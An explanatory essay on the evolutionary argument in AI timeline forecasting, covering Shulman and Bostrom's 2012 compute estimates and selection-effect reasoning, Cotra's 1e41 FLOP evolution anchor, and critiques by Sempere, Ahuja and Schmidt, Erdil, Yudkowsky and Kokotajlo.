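# Shulman and Bostrom's Evolutionary Argument in AI Timeline Forecasting, and Its Critics

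## What the 2012 paper argued and calculated

The evolutionary argument is that natural selection produced the human brain without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something equally intelligent in much less time. Some writers use the argument as a general reason to think that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) can be built. Others use it to estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution on computers.

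Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined both uses in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) and made a kind of estimate that later AI forecasters adopted. Shulman was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, and Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. They used "human-level" AI to mean systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

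The argument was already decades old. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) set out to show that intelligence is easier to construct than his colleagues assumed. He pointed out that capable minds had evolved separately in octopuses, crows, whales and elephants, and compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He put the gap between the computers of the day and an intelligent nervous system at a factor of a million, and thought that electronics could close it in a decade. Two years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) argued from a general principle that we should not expect to find a device in nature if it is too difficult for our technology to build, and that designing something as good as what we do find there is "not an impossibly difficult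 task".

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, we can too, before long. He took "before long" to mean within centuries, and expected finding the right algorithms to be a bigger obstacle than hardware. He thought the argument made a prima facie case, but listed several ways to resist it, including the possibility that evolution might have needed "an enormous amount of luck". Shulman and Bostrom wrote their paper as a commentary on his article, and most of it concerns this objection about luck.

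### Two forms of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separated two arguments that earlier writers had treated as one. Both start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence and assume that this was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that evolution would produce similar intelligence on most planets with life.

The next step in the argument from problem difficulty is that if human intelligence was non-hard for blind evolution to produce, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore probably produce it before too long. This does not depend on the engineers' methods, because the claim is that a search through the space of possible algorithms can find an intelligent one without too much trouble.

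Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant the last step. They were more worried about the step from evolution to engineers, because it rests on optimism about human researchers, which needs evidence from somewhere other than evolution. They also noted that too much optimism makes the evolutionary argument superfluous ("otiose", in the paper's word), since anyone who trusts AI researchers to find sufficiently clever new tricks should expect them to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. The argument therefore has force only for people who think engineers are somewhat better than blind search but would not count on them to solve a problem of unknown difficulty.

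The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more concrete. An evolutionary (or genetic) algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, tests them, and breeds new candidates from the best, with random changes. The argument adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to run as much selection as our ancestors went through, but on a human timescale. If so, engineers could get human-level intelligence by copying evolution's method without understanding the result. Assessing this premise requires an estimate of how much computation that would take.

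### The cost of rerunning evolution

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s, which the 2012 paper writes as FLOPS, is the number of these operations per second. The figures are so large that only factors of ten matter, and 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

Much of what evolution did is irrelevant to an AI engineer. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry cells use to handle energy, although evolving that chemistry may have taken a large part of all the selection in Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked at nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They noted that Eric Baum disagreed, arguing that the organisation of the genome, which is older, is itself a valuable aid to evolutionary search. They counted neurons instead of animals because testing each candidate usually takes most of the computation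 in an evolutionary algorithm, and testing intelligence plausibly requires simulating a brain as it develops and learns.

Insects dominate the neuron count. About 1e19 of them are alive, and Shulman and Bostrom assumed each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 1e5, which gives 1e24 in total. This is deliberately generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Another factor of ten for crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest brings the total to 1e25 neurons alive at any time. Humans before agriculture contributed fewer than 1e18, less than a ten-millionth of the total.

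The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. An extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. Models that treat groups of neurons together could take 2 to 3 orders of magnitude less. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real neuron, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and a model that also divides each neuron into many compartments adds 3 to 4 orders of magnitude to that. Shulman and Bostrom wanted to run a billion years of evolution in one year, which multiplies the required FLOP/s by 1e9.

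The table shows the results of the multiplication. Its last column gives the waiting time, starting from the fastest computer of the day, Japan's K computer (1e16 FLOP/s), and assuming that computing power grows tenfold every 6.7 years, the paper's rate for commodity machines.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole run | Years of growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 121 to 127 |
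| Simple neuron | 1,000 | 1e37 | 141 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 1.2e40 | 161 |
| Many compartments | 1.2e9 to 1.2e10 | 1.2e43 to 1.2e44 | 181 to 188 |

Shulman and Bostrom printed a range of 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times too small for the inputs they gave. With the same neurons and speed-up, 1e31 would allow each neuron only one operation every seventeen minutes, and they mention no model that uses anywhere near that few. The lower figure looks like a slip, though an unstated assumption could also explain it.

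The slip matters because a century of growth at 6.7 years per order of magnitude comes to just under 15 orders, which would take the K computer from 1e16 to about 1e31. That is almost exactly the lower end of the printed range, yet the same paragraph says a century would not be enough. Correcting the lower end to 1e34 strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's case, because it puts the least demanding simulation some twenty years further off, and a century of progress then falls clearly short.

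Sustaining 1e34 to 1e44 FLOP/s for a year (about 3e7 seconds) takes roughly 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP, which can be compared with estimates that count total operations.

None of this includes the computation a programmer would need to simulate bodies and a physically realistic environment, which evolution already had. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the microphysics, it would require an absurd amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom thought such accuracy was unlikely to be necessary, and expected an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. The upper bound depends on this judgement about what intelligence needs in order to evolve.

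They also expected very large savings elsewhere, because natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence and doesn't favor it for its own sake. Bigger brains use energy and slow maturation, so selection often works against them, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that no small change improves. A programmer could avoid much of this, for instance by setting a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

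Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all anyone knew, the saving in computation could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Applied to the simple-neuron figure of 1e37 FLOP/s, a saving of 5 orders leaves a wait of about 107 years, and a saving of 10 leaves about 74. A saving of 25 leaves 1e12 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of what the K computer could already do in 2012. These estimates of the saving span 20 orders of magnitude, nearly as many as the 21 that separate the K computer from the simple-neuron figure.

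Shulman and Bostrom doubted that computational savings could shrink the bound far enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed, since it might need a reduction of as many as thirty orders of magnitude. They gave no calculation to support this judgment about a quantity they had just called difficult to estimate even roughly. They could say firmly that faster hardware alone would not be enough within a century. They fell back on the argument from problem difficulty, which does not need the estimate but still assumes that intelligence was not hard to evolve. If that assumption is false, the estimate is not an upper bound either, because one would have to simulate a vast number of planets to produce intelligence once.

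### The selection effect

The assumption is questionable because we would observe our own evolution however unlikely it had been. Shulman and Bostrom described two possible worlds. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve them. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 1e1000 planets with life evolves such brains. In both worlds, every civilisation that looks back finds that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, because observers can find themselves only in places that produced observers.

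Shulman used sonar as a contrast in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, his slides for a talk on the same subject. Bats and dolphins have sonar, so it is probably not ridiculously hard to evolve, because if it were, we would not expect to see any. The same inference is suspect for intelligence, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe it. Moravec's principle that natural things cannot be impossibly difficult to design therefore works for sonar but fails for intelligence, the case he needed it for.

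The conclusion to draw instead depends on how one reasons from one's own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. The paper applies two rules for such reasoning to a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

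Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once you learn that it is low, heads is a hundred times likelier than tails, because everyone in the heads world has a low room number and only one in a hundred does in the tails world. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails then starts out a hundred times likelier, because it creates a hundred times as many people, and learning that your room number is low brings you back to even odds.

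Applied to evolution, SIA overwhelmingly favours Non-hard Intelligence, which yields 1e1000 times as many planets with people like us and so becomes 1e1000 times more likely relative to Hard Intelligence. Even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on Non-hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom qualified this slightly. Our late arrival on an old planet and the absence of visible aliens both count against very easy evolution, and once simulated observers are counted, SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though it still rules out extreme hardness. Uncomfortably, this argument uses hardly any biology. The same rule requires anyone who gives a positive probability to there being infinitely many observers like us to become certain of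 it, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that some readers would find such reasoning objectionable.

Under SSA, however, our existence is no evidence either way if the reference class is "evolved intelligent beings", because every member of that class, in either world, comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Anyone who reasons by SSA therefore has to look for evidence in parts of the biological record that observers were not guaranteed to find.

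### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, is one such part. Our existence guarantees that intelligence arose in our own line of descent, but not that it also arose in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Other examples are crows and ravens, which split from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants, which split about 100 million years ago. Evolving a fairly sophisticated brain from a worm's nervous system therefore cannot have needed extraordinary luck at every step, or it would not have happened several times on one planet.

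This evidence has gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once, so the worm may already have had a trait that rarely evolves and passed it on to all its descendants. No second species has reached the human level, which may mean that the last steps are hard, or only that the first species to get there takes over the niche and prevents a second. Shulman and Bostrom also worried that the octopus's kind of intelligence might not scale up, just as a chess program can beat people at chess but cannot be turned into a general intelligence.

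The timing evidence starts with the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that, on the contrary, intelligence is unlikely to evolve. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce us, and the planet is habitable for perhaps 5.5 billion in all. Carter saw no reason why the typical time to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so he reasoned that it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. He therefore concluded that it is probably much longer and that we evolved by a fluke.

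Carter supposed that the improbability lies in a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the period in which the planet is habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated how such steps behave with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the burglars who succeed. In those successes, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour each, because burglars who spent longer failed. Replacing one of these three with a lock that takes a million years on average would not change the times we hear about. Hanson's general finding, in *New Hard Steps Results*, is that the durations of hard steps are similarly distributed however much the steps differ in difficulty.

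We therefore can't infer from the record how hard each step was, but we can infer something about how many there were. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t grows as t to the power n. Among planets that complete all n steps, the share that do so within the first four-fifths of the habitable period, as Earth did, is then 0.8 to the power n. For seven steps that is 21 percent, the figure the paper takes from Hanson. For twenty steps it is about 1 percent, and for a hundred it is two in ten billion. Earth has around a billion habitable years left, which would be very unlikely if dozens of hard steps had been needed. Under the same model, it is unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

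In the online thread about the draft, *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a reader asked why a limit on the number of steps should encourage anyone about AI. A reply from the authors' side explained that one might have expected hundreds of improbable innovations in brain design. Ruling those out makes easier scenarios more probable and leaves engineers fewer difficult things to reproduce. This is reasonable, but a single step with odds of one in 1e1000 passes the timing test as easily as a mildly improbable one, so Hard Intelligence could still be true because of one such step. The probable location of that step is still encouraging, because if it was the origin of life or of complex cells, AI engineers don't have to reproduce it.

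More recently, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) have questioned whether there were any hard steps at all. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they propose that Earth's surface was at first unfit for several of the supposed steps, and that each followed once the environment allowed it. Geology would then explain our late arrival, and Carter's inference that intelligent life is a fluke would lose its main support. They offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the older model. If they are right, their account supports the non-hard premise with an argument that Shulman and Bostrom did not use.

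### What the paper concluded

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. They found that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while SSA has mixed implications and offers "perhaps moderate support", mostly for the period after nervous systems appeared. Without SIA, they wrote, the evidence remains consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. In *Introduction*, the guest editor's preface to the journal's first issue on the subject, Awret (2012) attributes a stronger conclusion to them, that human-level intelligence on an Earth-like planet is "not exceedingly improbable". Their own draft abstract also made a stronger claim, that the argument emerged "largely intact". The published abstract says that the objection from selection effects is either wholly or moderately defused, depending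 on disputed questions, and that other challenges remain.

In his reply to the commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to SIA and agreed about the octopuses, but he moved the evolutionary argument to "a secondary role" behind the case for simulating a human brain directly.

The paper gives no date for human-level AI and no probability of reaching it by any given year. Its only figure in years is that a century of hardware growth would not be enough for a brute-force rerun of evolution with none of the savings Shulman and Bostrom expected. They did not say how many years they meant by "before too long" for any other route to AI.

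## How Cotra's evolution anchor is calculated and used

Eight years after Shulman and Bostrom's paper, Ajeya Cotra used the same kind of estimate in a forecast with dates and probabilities, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra released it as a draft while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, raising economic growth roughly tenfold, from about 3 percent a year to 30.

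Cotra's report, which readers came to call the Biological Anchors report, uses six anchors. Each is a biological quantity that gives a first guess at how much computation it would take to train such an AI. The evolution anchor is the highest, at about 1e41 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons.

### Deriving the figure

Cotra calculates the evolution anchor by multiplying the time since the first neurons by a rate of computation. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first neurons to the split between animals and other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16.

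Cotra estimates the rate of computation from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any time, and she uses 1e21. She assumes each worm performs 10,000 FLOP/s, which is roughly in line with the about 7,500 synapses of the laboratory species *C. elegans*. Together the worms perform 1e25 FLOP/s. The 7 billion people alive today perform nearly as much, 7e24 FLOP/s, but for nearly all of evolutionary history there were few humans or none, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed much the same. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode. Multiplying 1e16 seconds by 1e21 animals and 1e4 FLOP/s gives 1e41 FLOP. She writes that she did not investigate these inputs very thoroughly and expects that more research could easily improve them.

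Using Shulman and Bostrom's inputs and their simple neuron model, a billion years of evolution comes to about 3e44 FLOP, some 3.5 orders of magnitude more than Cotra's total. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figures can be restated per neuron to show where the gap comes from.

| Input | Shulman and Bostrom, simple neuron | Cotra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 1e25 | 3e23 | 30 |
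| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | 30 |
| Duration in seconds | 3e16 | 1e16 | 3 |
| Total FLOP | 3e44 | 1e41 | 3,000 |

Cotra leaves out insects, which account for 1e24 of the neurons in the 2012 count. Including them at her 33 FLOP/s per neuron would only about quadruple her total. The choice of neuron model makes a bigger difference. With the model that needs the least compute in the 2012 paper, at 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, that paper's total falls to between 3e41 and 3e42 FLOP, which is close to hers.

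The two estimates share a method, but nothing in Cotra's derivation suggests that she took hers from the 2012 paper. The derivation draws on a blog post about the number of wild animals and a database of evolutionary dates, and does not mention Shulman and Bostrom. Later writers connected the two estimates. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review of criticisms, Ahuja and Schmidt discuss selection effects as a problem for Cotra's anchor and refer readers to Mark Xu's summary of the 2012 paper.

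### The anchor's place among the six

Cotra uses the anchors to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She then estimates when somebody could afford that much computation.

| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
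| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, about 1e24 FLOP, and adds roughly three orders of magnitude because machines learn less efficiently than children. (Cotra then raised the median further, because a very cheap transformative model would probably exist already.) For the neural network and genome anchors she uses a formula:

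training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, about 1e16 FLOP, or ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model. Training requires K × P^α horizons of experience, with α around 0.8. The neural network anchors take P from the proportions of existing networks, and the genome anchor takes it from the 750 million bytes in the human genome. Cotra thought any H from one second to several years was plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

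The evolution anchor represents the possibility that human-designed algorithms would need almost as much computation as simulating natural selection from a primitive start, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. It doesn't use the formula or depend on a particular model size.

Cotra gave the anchor a probability distribution with a median near 1e41 FLOP, a spread of about five orders of magnitude, and a left skew, meaning a long tail towards smaller amounts. The skew reflects the idea that as much computation as evolution used should be enough, and that far less might also be enough. She believed that engineers could improve on evolution, for example with smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness, and considered moving the whole distribution lower. She left it in place partly to compensate for computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of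 early animals, and called this an "easy fudge". Moving it down by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which would be odd because the evolution anchor assumes that our training methods work unusually badly.

The evolution anchor's 10 percent weight is the difference between two probabilities. Cotra judged it 80 percent likely that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would work, and 90 percent likely that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would. The 90 percent applies to the evolution anchor's whole distribution, half of which lies above 1e41 FLOP, so her probability that 1e41 FLOP would be enough can't be higher than about 85 percent.

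One of Cotra's reasons for the 90 percent was AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Its training took about 1e23 FLOP, which the worms perform in a hundredth of a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals, but it is far more capable. The comparison is good evidence about skills such as object recognition and motor control, but weaker evidence about learning new skills quickly, which Cotra acknowledged the models of 2020 had not clearly shown they could do. She thought a cautious reader could reasonably put the chance that every anchor is too low at 25 percent instead of 10, but did not see how anyone could defend 50.

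In the remaining 10 percent of cases, Cotra assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century. She called this somewhat conservative. The assumption makes the evolution anchor the effective upper limit of the forecast.

### From computation to dates

Three trends determine when each amount of computation becomes affordable. As Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains in a 2022 summary, Cotra assumed that:

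- better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors;
- the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after a fall of six orders of magnitude;
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the combined distribution that falls within the amount of computation affordable that year. It is about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Of the remaining 22 percent in 2100, 10 points represent the possibility that every anchor is too low, and 12 the possibility that one of the anchors is right but the computation is still too expensive.

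The evolution anchor accounts for some of those 12 points. In the model's default settings, the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion and uses 4e26 FLOP. By 2100, an economy that starts at about $20 trillion and grows 3 percent a year could spend about $2 trillion on a single run. At the lowest price the model allows, 1e24 FLOP per dollar, that would buy 2e36 FLOP. This is still nearly five orders of magnitude short of 1e41 FLOP, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

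The median barely depends on the evolution anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that dropping every anchor except the one for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the estimates. The anchor matters more to people who read the forecast as a limit. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, read the whole report this way in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He found the method useful even though he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised with him.

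In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Cotra said that she had focused on when the computation would be affordable, and that a shortage of data or training environments could cause further delay. She also thought that several specialised models might together transform the economy before any single model could.

### Is 1e41 FLOP high enough?

If evolution actually required much more than 1e41 FLOP, Cotra's forecast would change little. Even if the anchor became unaffordable this century, the probability for 2100 would fall by at most 10 percentage points, the anchor's weight in the forecast. The change would be larger for someone who doubts the other anchors but accepts that repeating what evolution did would probably work. Sempere, who wrote *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), found that argument particularly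 forceful.

Sempere objected that Cotra counted only neurons. How a neuron behaves depends on what the animal senses, so a rerun of evolution must also simulate the animals' environment, just as training the Go program AlphaGo required a simulated board. He did not know how detailed that environment would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s, while his comparison, a £1.2 billion weather-forecasting supercomputer, performs 6e16 FLOP/s and models only the atmosphere.

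One of Sempere's readers responded by estimating how much computation could go to the environment without changing the total much. The neurons already take 1e25 FLOP per simulated second, so the reader allowed another 4e24 for the environment. Spread over the Earth's surface, this gives each 10-by-10-metre square about 1e12 FLOP/s, roughly what the reader expected from a good graphics card. Dividing it among 1e21 worms instead would give each worm only 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card would raise the anchor by seven orders of magnitude, to 1e48 FLOP. The reader thought the worms' surroundings did not matter that much, and that simulating detailed surroundings for the larger animals would be enough.

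Another reply to Sempere's critics was that the cost of simulating a world may fall more slowly than the cost of training a model. If so, a bound that includes the environment would be reached later than Cotra's trends imply.

Shulman and Bostrom expected a simplified environment to be enough. This is plausible, but it changes what kind of bound the anchor is. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about twenty hours trying to estimate the compute for a minimal environment and gave up, partly because the result would rest on speculation about what evolution might have needed instead of on what it used. The estimates they collected leave the amount unsettled. Running Minecraft's hardware for the whole period adds about 5e27 FLOP, which is negligible, though a single Minecraft world could not hold 1e21 worms. A blogger who imagined simulating every atom at 1 FLOP per second arrived at 1e60.

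Ahuja and Schmidt also describe an objection by Jennifer Lin, who argued that evolution searched a far wider range of brain designs than researchers' algorithms can express. This too would raise the compute estimate, but neither she nor they could say by how much.

### Allowing for luck

The 1e41 FLOP figure covers evolution on one planet, where it succeeded. If only a fraction p of similar planets get from the first neurons to human-level intelligence, a programmer who reran the process would need 1/p attempts on average and would use an expected 1e41/p FLOP. If p is one in ten, this is 1e42, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. If p is one in a million, it is 1e47. In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence world, where p could be one in 1e1000, the anchor gives no useful bound. SIA rules out such extreme values but SSA does not, so the anchor depends on which assumption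 is right, and Cotra's derivation does not account for this.

However, repeatedly restarting the simulation from scratch wastes computation. The forecaster Ege Erdil, whose argument Ahuja and Schmidt report, relied on a remark by John Schulman that many independent runs are much less useful than one run that lasts many times longer. Under the power law for hard steps, the odds of success rise steeply with the length of a run, and a simulation doesn't have to stop when its planet becomes uninhabitable. Robin Hanson's later work on the spread of alien civilisations suggests about six hard steps and one expanding civilisation per 1e20 planets. At odds of one in 1e20, repeated runs would take 1e61 FLOP, but with six hard steps, a single run about 2,000 times longer would make success likely and take about 2e44 FLOP.

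Erdil concluded that correcting for luck adds at most six orders of magnitude to the anchor, which would put it no higher than 1e47 FLOP, though this depends heavily on Hanson's model. Erdil also argued that the correction might be zero, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared in the last 10 million years, while evenly spaced hard steps would put the last one about 300 million years ago. That would support a zero correction for an engineer who can start from something like an ape's brain, but a rerun of evolution from the first neurons would still have to get past that last hard step.

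### Limits from energy

To avoid counting animals, Ahuja and Schmidt built on another estimate of Erdil's, which treats the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, equal to k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Erdil took an energy budget of 4e24 joules a year, which allows about 1e47 erasures a year at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space. He then reduced this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because each FLOP takes many erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution, and the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin. This leaves 1e45 FLOP over a billion years.

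Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human, assuming that the average joule of sunlight produces less computation than a joule used by a person. They reported ceilings of 6e40 FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2e40 FLOP using the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. They proposed the lower one as a new upper bound.

The inputs they describe do not lead to these numbers. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) gives the brain's power use as about 20 watts. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on that power uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP. Erdil's energy budget over a billion years is 4e33 joules, enough at that rate for 2e47 FLOP, which is about three million times the reported ceiling. An unstated deduction, perhaps for sunlight that never reaches a living thing, might explain the difference. Without such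 a deduction, the corrected ceiling is about two million times Cotra's estimate and is no reason to lower it. Even a correct energy ceiling would not resolve Sempere's objection, because simulating a natural process on a computer can take far more energy than the process itself.

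## Whether the evolutionary bound is too loose or irrelevant

Even if 1e41 FLOP would be enough to produce human-level intelligence, the figure may be of little use to a forecaster. Critics have argued that the bound is too loose, because engineers will need so much less computation that knowing the upper limit hardly narrows down the date. They have also argued that it is irrelevant, because evolution and engineering are such different processes that the computation used by one has no bearing on the computation needed by the other. Only the second objection, if correct, would make the figure useless, since even a loose bound rules out the possibility that AI will need more than 1e41 FLOP.

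### How loose the bound is

Cotra accepted that evolution used more computation than an engineer would need. Ecology determines how many worms are alive, regardless of how many a search for intelligence needs, and a population ten times larger than necessary makes the total computation ten times larger too. Natural selection also gets a noisy signal of fitness. A well-designed animal may be eaten young, and it takes many lives for such accidents to average out, whereas a programmer can give every candidate the same test. Cotra left the anchor unshifted, which is sensible for a ceiling, since a ceiling ought to err on the high side, but a poor choice for a best guess, because the computation an engineer could avoid need not equal the computation she may have missed.

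While Cotra's trends in algorithms, computing prices and spending all last, they multiply a developer's effective compute by almost 1e4 every ten years. If the evolutionary anchor is ten orders of magnitude too high, a forecaster who relies on it alone will predict a date at least 25 years too late, and the error will be larger once prices and spending level off.

Karnofsky used the evolutionary bound only for distant dates. Cotra's projections imply that by 2100 somebody could afford to run as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky said he would be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and put the probability that it would at about two in three. His estimates for 2036 and 2060 rest on the anchors that require less computation.

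### Yudkowsky's dialogue

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that such figures are irrelevant. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute where Shulman was working in 2012. The piece is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and a series of forecasters, most of whose lines he made up. The forecasters are trying to predict when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general intelligence of a human.

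The earliest example is Moravec's 1988 book, which estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and that supercomputers would match this by about 2010. They did so in 2008, without producing AGI. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge, and that Moravec could graph only the first of these.

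This may be unfair to Moravec. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the passage he took to be the source. In it, Moravec calculates that if hardware kept improving at the same rate, a machine with humanlike computing power would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Christiano read Moravec as predicting that AI would have large effects sometime between those years, with wide error bars.

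After a short exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2023, the dialogue moves to about 2006. A character called Somebody on the Internet has added up the computation in all brains before modern humans, reached 1e43 operations, and concluded that AGI isn't coming any time soon. (Yudkowsky remembered only that the exponent was forty-something.) Somebody believes he has corrected Moravec, who counted the computation needed to run a brain but forgot the computation needed to design one.

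Yudkowsky replies that both made the same mistake. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they also use computation very differently, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it. In his view, researchers who invent an architecture and then train it use computation so differently from evolution that there is no point in comparing the totals.

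The final visitor speaks for Open Philanthropy and presents Cotra's report, which gives a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky answers with Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. He also disputes the assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two or three years. If that were right, he says, techniques from 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program that did it a decade later. He thinks progress comes from new methods that use computation differently, and that AI developers will look for the cheapest and quickest one. He declines to name a year, but admits that his behaviour implies a median "well before 2050".

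Yudkowsky is right to reject the conclusion he gives to Somebody. Even if 1e43 operations would be enough, AGI could arrive next year by a route that needs less computation, so the figure is no reason to expect a long wait. But he is wrong to treat Somebody's mistake as the same as Moravec's. A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, whereas a successful rerun of evolution would produce one. The evolutionary total can therefore be an upper limit on the computation needed to develop AGI, unlike the amount needed to run one brain.

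### Birds, aircraft and ships

A comparison with flight supports part of Yudkowsky's case. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the common argument that AI must be difficult because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. He considered these traits almost no evidence of difficulty, because evolution typically produces them even when a simple, inefficient design would serve human purposes nearly as well or better. Birds are complex too, but people solved the tricky problems of flight soon after they had engines as powerful as birds.

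If AI is like flight, the evolution anchor is far too high, because engineers can skip most of what evolution did. But the comparison also counts against Yudkowsky's stronger claim that biological quantities are irrelevant, since the power of a bird was a fair guide to when people would fly. Kokotajlo offered his argument as weak evidence for anchoring on the computation done by one human brain over one lifetime. Cotra's unadjusted figure for this, 1e24 FLOP, is 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

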